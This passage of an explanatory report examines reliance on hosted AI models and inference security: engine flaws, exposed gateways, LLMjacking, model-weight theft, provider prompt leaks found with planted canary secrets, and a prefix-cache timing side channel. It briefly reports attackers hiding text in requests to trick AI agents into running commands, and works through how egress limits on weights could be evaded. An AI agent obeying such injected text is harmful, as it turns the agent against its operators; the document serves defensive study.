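The same problem affects larger studies, because researchers can't estimate the harm from a long outage by multiplying the harm from a short one. During a four-hour outage, a programmer can review old code and an official can answer the easy emails. Over a month, the postponed work has to be done, and the backlog may do harm that no single day of delay did. But a month also gives an organisation time to adapt by signing a contract with another provider, bringing back an old procedure or hiring temporary staff. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

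How long a team has used AI also affects whether it has the skills to work without it. If an outage comes two years after a team started using AI, its members may still remember how they worked before, but a team hired entirely since then may have no earlier method to return to. Studies from 2023 could not include a team of the second kind, because ChatGPT was only a few months old.

### Could people and other models fill the gap?

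Sceptics can point out that much of the deployment is shallow. Besides the many federal pilots, ARI cites a 2025 MIT survey in which 60% of organisations had evaluated generative AI tools built for enterprises, but only 5% had put one into production. The survey is over a year old and the field moves fast, but it is still a reason not to treat every trial as a dependency. Sceptics can add that most institutions worked without language models for decades and still employ people who remember how. Hua's developers also suggest that if one model disappears, another can often replace it.

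Each of these points is weaker for the future than for the present. The human fallback, for example, could weaken if people lose their skills. All ten of Oh's participants said that using language models had impeded the development of their skills, and one called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", but these are self-reports from people chosen for their heavy use. By contrast, according to Wu's summary, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They seem to have learned from it. Whether people gain or lose skills by using a tool probably depends on whether they still do the task themselves.

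Staffing is a more serious worry than memory, because an organisation can lose the people it would fall back on in a single round of cuts. Brookings notes that the Trump administration explicitly linked deploying AI to cutting the federal workforce. If an agency cuts the people who used to process a form, an outage has greater consequences, but the system's entry in the AI inventory stays the same. Agencies may also lack people who can repair or replace the system. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed federal systems whose origin is known.

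It is harder for people to take over when an agent fails than when a chatbot does. A chatbot's user usually has the document open and knows what to do next. An agent may have run overnight, changing files, sending messages or moving cases along with nobody following each step, so whoever takes over must first work out what it finished and what it left half done. Over half of federal agencies are adopting agentic systems, according to the American Security Project, although "adopting" may again include small trials.

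Interchangeable models protect only customers who have prepared to switch. Those customers need an account with a second provider, approval to send it their data, and tools that work with both models. The second provider also needs spare capacity when many others are switching, and the American Security Project reports that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. A provider that can normally handle one extra hospital's requests may be unable to handle those of every customer of a failed rival.

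The reply to the sceptics therefore identifies plausible ways that use could turn into reliance, and reliance into criticality, but it doesn't show that this has happened across essential services. To show that, organisations would have to record how many people could take over a task, how fast they could work and when they last practised. Federal disclosures fall short of this. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information about how agencies manage their risks.

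### How far the evidence goes in each sector

The tolerable delays and fallbacks below are estimates based on the kind of work involved. They cover hosted language models and exclude older machine learning.

| Sector | What could stop | Tolerable delay | Fallback, and what could remove it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian government | Drafting, searching, sorting cases | Days for most office work, hours for some benefits and policing | Staff, unless the agency has cut them | Wide use; reliance likely in places; criticality not shown |
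| Defence | Analysis for targeting and planning | Minutes to hours during operations | Analysts with older tools, if enough remain | Operational use reported; criticality plausible but hidden by secrecy |
| Finance | Research, coding, customer service | Hours to days | Other models, unless they fail or fill up too | Reliance measured in trading; markets kept working |
| Health care | Notes, summaries, some advice to clinicians | Minutes to days, depending on the task | Clinicians, if they have the time | Use documented; reliance unmeasured |
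| Emergency services | Call handling, coordination | Seconds to minutes | Dispatchers, unless the service has cut them | Use claimed; reliance and criticality unknown |
| Software development | Writing and testing new code | Usually hours to days | Other models and programmers' own skill | Best evidence of reliance; harm mostly indirect |

Software development could still become critical indirectly. A day's delay harms almost nobody if it holds up a new feature, but it might harm people if it holds up a repair to a hospital system under attack. Wu's finding that releases fall by a third during a long outage matters most in such emergencies, but they are rare and none of the natural experiments captured one.

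The public case that AI inference is critical is strongest in defence, because reports describe hosted models being used in live operations where time is short. In civilian government and finance, a typical short outage at one provider looks like a costly nuisance. Health care and emergency services call for more caution than the thin evidence might suggest, because a delay that would be minor in financial trading could lead to a death in an ambulance control room. Even a small amount of reliance on inference would therefore make it critical in these services.

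## How do attackers break into serving systems, and what do they take?

In the break-ins that investigators have described, attackers get in through stolen keys, gateways, servers that anyone on the internet can reach, and bugs in inference engines. They mostly leave the service running so that they can use it themselves or keep collecting the credentials that pass through it.

Most of the published evidence comes from companies that sell security products. They benefit when the threat looks large and have little reason to report that attacks were rare. The software flaws are fairly well established, because maintainers usually confirmed them by issuing a fix. Claims about how often attackers succeed deserve more doubt.

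### One flaw, copied from engine to engine

An inference engine often runs as several processes on several machines, and these processes constantly send each other messages. Many engines use ZeroMQ, a general-purpose messaging library, and pack the messages with pickle, a format built into Python. Unpacking a pickle can run code that the sender put inside it. This is acceptable when every sender is trusted, but if the engine accepts messages from the network without checking who sent them, a stranger can run programs on the machine.

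Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several other engines. It published the pattern in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. Programmers had copied the code between projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's programmers borrowed from both for Max Server.

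| Software | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that carries only data (October 2024) |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default (May 2025) |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
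| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed. The Hacker News, a security news site, says the flaw was not fixed, but that vLLM avoids it by defaulting to a newer engine. If so, operators who deliberately kept the older engine may still be vulnerable.

The severity of the flaws is also debatable. Oligo calls them critical, a label that normally starts at 9 on the industry's ten-point scale, but The Hacker News lists scores of 8.0 for vLLM and 8.8 for TensorRT-LLM. The danger depends largely on whether outsiders can reach the port that receives the messages. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet and believes that some belong to working inference servers, but it doesn't say how many, and plenty of unrelated software uses ZeroMQ. It demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but describes no real victims.

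An intruder who controls an engine can take customers' prompts and the model's weights, and can usually reach other machines in the same cluster. Engine bugs can also send one customer's output to another without an intruder. Because of copied code, a company that kept SGLang as a backup for vLLM might have thought it had two independent systems when both contained the same vulnerability.

### Servers left open to the internet

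Many operators make break-ins easier by letting anyone on the internet connect to their AI software. The most recent large count comes from Censys (2026), which scans the public internet, identifies software by how each address responds, and sells the results. Censys found AI-related software at 267,915 addresses in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026).

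Most of these addresses are probably not inference servers. The count covers 44 products, and 113,926 of the addresses are for n8n, which companies use to connect AI agents to other services. Censys found over 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). OpenClaw's first release with a control panel came out in January 2026, so if Censys included these panels in its total, they make up about half of the nine-month growth.

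Scanning has limits too. One company can have many addresses, and an address that responds may still require a password. In a July preview, Censys counted about 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000. Its later count was 26,000 lower but showed almost the same growth rate, which suggests that the total depends heavily on what Censys decides to count.

The n8n figures are still worrying, because these servers store credentials for the services they connect. According to Pogorelec, 76.1% of the servers that report a version run a release affected by at least one vulnerability scored 9.0 or higher. Sabin cautions that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit a given server. More relevant to model serving, Censys's preview found that the number of exposed copies of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, had nearly doubled in nine months. Attackers were already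 exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that let them reach its database without logging in.

Attackers are looking for such servers. Researchers measure this with honeypots, which are decoy servers that record break-in attempts. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that honeypots run by the security company GreyNoise logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, most of them reconnaissance. Techzine reports that separate honeypots run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions, or 972 a day, in a campaign that sold access to the AI servers it found. One automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions, so neither figure measures the number of attackers or victims.

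### Why a gateway is worth attacking

A gateway may hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other providers, along with a database password and permissions in the company's cloud account. Keeping the keys off developers' laptops limits the damage when a laptop is stolen, but it makes the gateway a much better target than any laptop.

In August 2026 Microsoft, which sells security software and cloud services, described three intrusions. In the first, attackers broke into a LiteLLM gateway, probably by combining two flaws that let an outsider run commands without logging in. They copied the provider keys, the master key and the database password from the gateway's settings. They then used the password to open the database and take the lesser keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed rival miners and left themselves a way back in.

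The second victim ran RAGFlow, which finds passages in a company's documents and passes them to a model. The attackers changed the program to send them a copy of every provider key that users entered from then on, but did not install a miner. Replacing the stolen keys, the standard advice after a break-in, would have given the attackers the new ones too, unless someone had first found the altered code.

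In the third intrusion, attackers broke into Kestra, a workflow automation tool, searched neighbouring programs for secrets and mined cryptocurrency. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders got in through the exposed applications, but low confidence about which flaw let them run code in RAGFlow. It names no victims and doesn't explain how it chose the cases, so they are examples of what attackers do and can't be used to estimate how often they do it. Of the three products, only LiteLLM is a gateway.

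*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, also from August 2026, found similar behaviour on decoys run by the cloud-security company Wiz. The decoys imitated LiteLLM, the model-running program Ollama, the database ChromaDB, and several tools for building agents. Attackers exploited one of the two LiteLLM flaws from Microsoft's case to install a miner, then returned a normal-looking reply so that the gateway's connection test appeared to succeed. Outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine both flaws.

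The attackers' tools were surprisingly specialised. Some read LiteLLM's master key from the program's memory, because no file on the disk contained it. On decoys that still had the default master key, attackers asked the model for its name, which helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use up the account's quota or move on. One intruder hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder.

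Wiz also saw attempts to use text hidden in requests to trick AI agents into running commands. It recorded the commands but not the text, and the example prompt it published is a reconstruction.

The study shows that somebody has built tools to attack particular gateways and is using them. Readers can't calculate how often attacks happen or succeed, because Wiz doesn't report the number of decoys, attacks or attackers. Honeypots are also meant to be found and entered, so they attract people who scan the whole internet for easy targets and usually miss an attacker who spends weeks studying one chosen company. A gateway that is patched, requires a login and sits on a private network would have avoided most of the attacks Wiz recorded.

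### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Malicious code in a gateway's own software can compromise the gateway even if it is kept off the internet. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own.

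PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, or 46 according to FutureSearch, which analysed the attack. In that time, the two versions were downloaded 46,996 times. This is an upper limit on the number of machines affected, because automated systems may download the same package repeatedly.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's understanding of how the attackers got in. LiteLLM checked its code with a security scanner called Trivy but had not fixed which version to use, so when attackers compromised Trivy, the bad version ran inside LiteLLM's build system. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases, even though it didn't need them.

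Many victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 88% of them allowed the poisoned versions, so a developer who installed one of those packages during the attack could have received the malware too. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made gateway image were safe, because that image specified exact versions of its components.

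According to Trend Micro, another security vendor, people noticed the malware only because a bug made it launch endless copies of itself, which crashed a machine. Better-written malware might have stayed online much longer. LiteLLM has since separated its build steps and begun signing its gateway images so that customers can check where a release came from. It also planned to replace its long-lived publishing passwords with temporary ones.

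### Stolen keys and the bills they run up

An attacker with a valid key doesn't need to find a flaw. Developers sometimes publish keys by accident in code on GitHub, and attackers also steal passwords and take over logged-in sessions. Attackers are getting faster at finding credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which AI agents compromised thousands of them in under six hours.

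LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described how, in the early market, some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people in sanctioned countries or people a provider had banned. Sysdig, a security vendor that reported the practice early on, estimated that a victim could lose over $100,000 a day.

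By November 2026 investigators had seen losses of that size. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that charges in some of these incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. The victims considered these cases serious enough to call in Mandiant, so a typical theft probably costs much less.

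A thief with a stolen key to a hosted model can run up charges quickly. A hidden cryptocurrency miner is limited by the speed of the computer it infects, but the key gives access to the provider's chips, up to the account's limit. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) cites one case with over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or about 17 per second. In several incidents, the attackers switched on the cloud company's AI models for a victim that had never used them.

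Some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access. The sellers pool stolen keys behind what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that spread customers' requests across many victims' accounts. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while passing almost $1 million in costs to a single company. A mixer looks much like any other discount reseller to buyers, so some people who use cheap relays may be using stolen accounts without knowing it.

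Spending caps and quotas limit the loss, and Google recommends both. But limiting the loss can cause an outage if the company's own products depend on the same account. Once a thief uses up the quota, the company's requests fail too, and cancelling the stolen key stops every program that relied on it.

Attackers also steal keys from providers. Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, had customers' secrets stolen in October 2026 and described its breaches as part of this wave of attacks, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

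Some attackers have motives other than money. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group ran AI models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The group got free computing power and avoided some outside monitoring. A provider that searches its customers' requests for signs of hacking can't inspect requests to a model running somewhere else.

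### Stealing the model itself

For a developer that keeps its model weights private, their theft may be the most serious loss. Unlike a stolen key, a stolen copy of the weights cannot be cancelled. Whoever has it can run the model without the developer's filters, logs or account bans, and can train it further to remove its refusals.

Serving makes the weights harder to guard because it multiplies the copies. A developer can keep a model inside one closely watched cluster during training. Once the model is on sale, every group of chips that answers requests needs all the weights in memory. The 70-billion-weight model described earlier takes up 140 GB, so each copy needs at least two 80 GB chips, and a hundred such groups hold a hundred copies. The disks from which the machines restart hold more. Some of these copies may sit in another company's data centres, as when Amazon Bedrock runs Claude.

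The gateways and workflow tools that attackers favour hold no weights, so those break-ins offer little evidence about the risk of weight theft. Engines do hold weights, and The Hacker News lists model theft among the possible results of the ShadowMQ flaws. In an undated report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not observed state-backed hackers directly attacking frontier models. That is mildly reassuring at most, since the best state hackers work hard to avoid being seen. The group had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy models by sending them many questions and training another model on the answers. This requires no break-in and produces an imitation, not the original weights.

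In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale of five security levels (SL), each defined by the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop. The examples here are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

| Level | Attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone trying default passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | Hackers who put miners on any open server |
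| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An organised LLMjacking group, or a bribed engineer |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations | A spy agency with many other targets |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A major power determined to get one particular model |

RAND advised developers to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, but a company with customers on several continents has strong commercial reasons to keep copies on many.

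One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic introduced early limits of this kind when it tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The defence works because the weights are far larger than the answers a model produces. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second sends out about 20 kilobytes of text a second. If the operator capped outgoing data at ten times that rate, copying 140 GB of weights would take about eight days, which would give defenders a chance to notice. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, the same copy would take under two minutes.

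A capable attacker could shorten the wait to two days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. An attacker who controlled a hundred servers could copy the full weights in about two hours by taking a different piece from each, so a limit on each server is weak unless the whole site has one too. The developer also has to move weights to new data centres, and any exception it makes to these limits for those transfers becomes a target.

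Limits on outgoing data do very little to protect customers' conversations, because conversations are small. Ten thousand conversations of 10,000 tokens each come to about 400 megabytes of text, which an attacker could send out from a single server under the same cap in just over half an hour.

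## How has customer data leaked from inference providers?

Stolen prompts are harder to notice than stolen computing capacity because copying text doesn't increase anyone's bill. Customers usually learn of a leak only if the provider notices it and tells them. In 2026 Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, looked for leaks without relying on providers to report them. It sent AI services secrets of its own and watched for anyone who tried to use them.

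In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026) reported break-ins at three inference providers and the theft of prompts. He also reported that companies ignored zero data retention (ZDR), the promise not to store prompts after processing them.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and canary credentials, which are working but worthless keys planted in only one place, so that any use of a key shows that someone read the text containing it. The credentials included keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. These keys opened real but empty accounts that logged everything a visitor did, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

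Suppose the team puts a new AWS key in one prompt and sends that prompt once, to provider A. The secret part of the key is 40 random characters, so nobody will guess it. If a stranger logs in with the key the next day, they must have got it from that prompt, and Dragos can look up which model, route and privacy setting the prompt used. A company that finds a thief using one of its ordinary passwords can rarely be as sure of the source, because the password may be in a configuration file, on several laptops and in an old email.

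One stolen key proves that the prompt containing it leaked, but if the prompt went through a router, either the router or the provider could have leaked it. Sending more keys through different routers to different providers can show which one did. If a thief uses keys that reached provider A through three different routers, but none that went through the same routers to provider B, then A almost certainly leaked them.

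Dragos also mapped the routes its requests took. Each request contained a link to an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly broken requests to expose the chain of systems, because each router wraps the next system's error message in its own. It traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

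An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used cloud key. A model may open a link to answer a question, and security software may open one to check it for malware, but logging in to a stranger's cloud account is much harder to explain innocently.

### Intruders at three providers

The planted keys revealed intruders at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dates from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to the provider during a few short windows in late October. Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys in those windows, each in a single request.

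Dragos's evidence that prompts leaked is very strong. Its explanations of how they leaked are plausible but less certain:

| What Dragos observed | Its interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The thief had keys from requests that the provider rejected before any model ran | The thief was copying requests at the provider's front door | The thief was reading a log of all incoming requests |
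| Someone used keys from two providers together, almost immediately, from one rented server | One attacker had broken into both | One criminal bought prompts from two others |
| In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR flag | The flag does not stop an intruder who is already inside | The provider stored prompts that it had promised not to store |

ZDR would have prevented the theft if the thief read the requests from a log, but not if the thief copied them as they arrived, even if the provider honoured it perfectly. KBY Technologies favours the explanation that the requests were copied on arrival, but points out that nobody has confirmed the cause.

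The thieves sought money and further access. They tested some keys within hours, listed stored files, searched for more credentials and tried to add users so they could get back in. They also tried to switch on AI models in the accounts, as LLMjackers do. AWS received tens of thousands of requests made with the planted keys. On November 1 one attacker also used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to check that keys the attacker already had still worked.

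The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). This is an inference, but a safe one for the October windows, because Dragos's prompts made up only part of the provider's traffic, and a thief who could identify them would have had good reason not to copy them.

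### Resellers who read the prompts

In other cases, the providers themselves collected the data. On one open marketplace for inference, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models cheaply and logged whatever customers sent. Dragos traced several of them to what looked like home internet connections. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos's test servers as administrator.

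That person was not a sophisticated attacker and didn't need to be, because anyone could obtain passwords through the marketplace by selling capacity below the going rate. Some of the cheap capacity there runs on stolen keys, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, so a customer may be paying a seller who reads the prompts and bills the computing to someone else.

Customers could also end up on the marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found a separate router quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. Its operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped. Dragos names neither the router nor the marketplace, and does not say that the marketplace belongs to OpenRouter.

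### A laboratory that opened the links

From July to October, Dragos also sent prompts containing planted links to the models of a Chinese AI laboratory, whose systems opened the links in over half of the prompts. They did so in about two thirds of the requests that asked for no data collection or for zero data retention (ZDR). These privacy settings evidently did not stop the systems from opening links. The private requests may have taken different routes, so the higher share doesn't show that the settings attracted attention.

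Some of these prompts had gone to American companies that resell the laboratory's models. A customer might choose an American host to keep prompts from a model's Chinese developer, but this fails if the host passes requests on to the developer instead of running the model on its own machines.

In one case, Dragos sent a provider a prompt containing a planted link, and 24 days later somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, an office messaging app. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. When Dragos reported the link to the provider, it gave only the first eight characters, so whoever posted the link must have had a stored copy of the rest. KBY Technologies concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt. A stored list of links would explain the episode equally well, perhaps with staff looking up the link Dragos had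 reported. Either way, someone had kept at least part of a customer's prompt for more than three weeks.

Moore's post does not name the laboratory, but reports soon connected it with MiniMax, whose models many other companies also offer. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company involved. By November 22 OpenRouter had emailed users of MiniMax models to warn that third parties might have read their prompts and answers. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that someone had opened the researcher's links between 40 and 130 hours after the requests.

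MiniMax says its own security monitoring system opened the links, though Reuters described whoever opened them as unidentified, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises MiniMax's notice of November 24, according to which the system extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as zero data retention (ZDR).

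MiniMax says it recorded only links and IP addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that anyone had disclosed prompts or answers to third parties. It has deleted the recorded links and disabled the system on the forwarding paths it has confirmed.

This account fits the automatic visits fairly well, and a log of links could also explain the Feishu episode. But it does not justify ignoring ZDR, because a link can itself be a secret. Many companies share documents through private links that work for anyone who has them, and a system that opens such a link may fetch the document. The reassurance also covers only the requests that MiniMax checked.

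Novita, another host, traced part of the problem to its own mistake. According to Cornelißen, a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's official service. Novita said that third parties might have read or stored the contents, but gave no dates. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, sensibly told users of three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed, since replacing a password is much easier than proving that nobody read it.

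### What OpenRouter did

OpenRouter had offered customers a setting that sent their requests only to endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR), but some of those endpoints had not protected the text. (An endpoint is one provider's offer of one model.) In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on November 22, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

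Neither number measures how many providers misbehaved, because one provider may have dozens of endpoints and OpenRouter removed some as a precaution. By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the same three that the attackers broke into, so customers who want to avoid them elsewhere don't know which companies they are.

OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continually. It is also looking for network paths through which providers pass requests to other companies, and it will require assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint's ZDR status. Continual testing should catch careless providers and thieves who use what they find, but a provider that stores prompts and never uses the bait would still pass.

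Outsiders broke into the three hosting providers and stole the text. Rašić (2026) argues in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* that there was no security breach, because the system worked as designed and some providers broke their promises. That is a fair description of the MiniMax case, but not of what happened at the hosting providers.

### From a cloud company to Notion's customers

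People's data can leak through a provider they have never heard of. Fireworks, the host that lost customers' secrets in October 2026, has more than 10,000 customers. One of them was Notion, whose software many companies use for notes, documents and project plans. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify data for Insights, a feature that helped customers understand their use of AI.

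Greig quotes both companies' notices, which give this sequence for 2026:

- October 6: Fireworks discovered a first breach. Investigators later found that a well-known criminal group had stolen account and billing information, along with secrets that let people or programs log in.
- October 23: Criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines.
- October 24: An intruder used that company to reach the Fireworks machines and ran a program on them. The attackers got internal data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data.
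- November 2: Notion learned of the incident. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted all its data there.
- November 6: Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data. Notion began another investigation.
- November 9: Fireworks published an updated notice about both breaches.

The exposed material included some conversations with Notion's AI, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

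An employee might ask Notion's AI to summarise a disciplinary meeting. The employee's company chose Notion, Notion chose Fireworks, and Fireworks chose the cloud company that the criminals attacked. The colleague the meeting was about had no say in these choices. An employer that had checked Notion's own security could still have missed the weak point, because it was three contracts away.

Notion heard about the incident nine days after the intruder reached the machines, and about the possible loss of customer data four days after that. Investigations take time, so the delay doesn't prove that Fireworks was careless, but attackers can act sooner. Those who stole Dragos's keys tried some of them within hours. Notion's deletion on November 2 could limit later losses but couldn't recover anything the intruder had already copied.

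The second breach exposed customer data through research and development machines. Companies tend to guard these machines less closely than the servers that handle customer requests, because engineers need freedom to experiment on them. Engineers also like to use realistic data to test new models or reproduce faults, and customers' text commonly ends up on less protected machines this way.

### Stored samples and an open storage account

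Together AI, another host of open-weight models, leaked customers' prompts after a coding agent mistakenly included an access token for a private data store in public code on GitHub. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider used the token to download samples of the prompts, then tested secrets found in them. The samples came from requests to three models, mainly on June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14.

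Cornelißen reports that Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents. The new default is probably the more important change, because people and agents will keep publishing credentials by accident, and a leaked token does much less harm when the store it gives access to contains no prompts.

An attacker took over a server that Phala had put into production without its full security protections, and read prompts as the server processed them. Phala's warning covered requests for one DeepSeek model that arrived through OpenRouter between October 21 and November 8.

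OpenRouter's response to Moore's findings links to the notices from Together, Phala and Novita. The dates in Together's notice roughly match the break-in that Dragos places in mid-July, and those in Phala's cover the late-October windows. Together and Phala may therefore be two of the three providers that Dragos did not name, but Dragos has not confirmed this.

The largest exposure by number of files came from a cloud storage account that 302.ai, which sells access to many companies' models, left open to the internet. The news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files there, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). These chat logs made up less than 1% of the files. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the files also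 included business documents.

Some of the files were customer support logs for sex dolls. The customers presumably thought they were talking to a shop and may never have heard of 302.ai. Cybernews did not confirm that anyone with bad intentions had opened the files, so the evidence of harm is weaker than in Dragos's breaches, where thieves demonstrably used the keys.

### How often do providers lose data?

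Nobody can calculate a breach rate from these cases. The relevant sample size is the number of providers that Dragos tested, not the two million prompts, because even a million prompts to one company reveal only that company's security. OpenRouter advertises more than 80 providers and removed three, or less than 4%, but that isn't a breach rate either, because OpenRouter hasn't said what each of the three did wrong.

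The canary method also misses thieves who never try the credentials they steal. A competitor who stole prompts to read product plans would have no reason to use an AWS key, and a careful spy would avoid one that might be a trap. The three breaches Moore found are therefore a minimum for the services and months he tested.

Public notices are also an uneven record. OpenRouter says some affected providers have published nothing. A company that investigates and publishes its findings, as Together and Phala did, can look less safe than a rival that has never checked.

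Dragos is also a security vendor, but there is other evidence for its findings. OpenRouter removed providers after its own investigations, MiniMax admitted that its system had opened links from zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, and other companies described their own leaks.

None of the companies named in these incidents is OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The largest developers have bigger security teams and can keep a request within fewer companies, and Dragos considers it safest to send prompts directly to the company that provides the service. The absence of a known theft is mildly reassuring, but customers of the three hosting providers knew of none either until Dragos contacted them. Large companies also keep some material. Cornelißen reports that one big American provider opened a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Although a search service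 has good reason to open links, there is little obvious reason for it to return to a customer's private link months later.

Buying directly from the developer also helps only if the developer behaves well. A customer who bought directly from MiniMax would have avoided every router and reseller, but would still have sent the links to the company whose systems were opening them.

### Why deletion promises did not prevent the leaks

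Some of the leaked text came from copies that the provider didn't need in order to answer requests, such as Together's samples. Other text leaked while a company was still handling the request, before any rule about deletion applied. The judgements below assume that the company where the leak happened had really stored nothing after answering:

| Incident | Where the text was | Would storing nothing have prevented the leak? |
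|---|---|---|
| Dragos's largest breach | Passing through the provider, or in a log of incoming requests | Only if it was in a log |
| Marketplace sellers | The sellers' own logs | Mostly, but these sellers logged prompts on purpose |
| MiniMax | Incoming requests and security logs | Partly, since the system could still have opened links on arrival |
| Fireworks | Data within reach of development machines | Probably for chats, but not for datasets that customers chose to store |
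| Together AI | Stored samples | Yes |
| Phala | A running server | No |
| 302.ai | Open cloud storage | Yes, for the chat logs |

In practice, ZDR is often just a setting sent with a request. Dragos warns that it binds only the first company that receives the request. The setting works only if every company that handles the request obeys it and passes it on, and it can't itself stop a machine from saving the text. Dragos recommends that customers choose the providers behind a router themselves instead of accepting the default pool. This reduces the number of companies that have to honor the setting, though an intruder at any of them can still read the prompts as they arrive.

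## Can someone learn another user's prompt without breaking in?

An ordinary customer can sometimes find out what another customer has sent by timing the provider's replies. If customers share a prefix cache, a fast reply shows that one of them recently sent the same text.

### How a fast reply gives text away

The engine finds reusable text by labelling each block of tokens with a hash. Addagada gives the rule, which in simplified form is

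h_j = H(h_(j-1), tokens of block j)

where H is the hash function and h_j is the label of block j. Changing one early word changes every later label, but nothing in the formula identifies the customer.

Suppose that someone has got hold of a draft merger agreement and wants to know whether anybody is working on it with a particular AI service. These timings are invented:

| Text sent | Time to first token |
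|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 900 milliseconds |
| The draft agreement | 150 milliseconds |
| The draft with its first word changed | 900 milliseconds |

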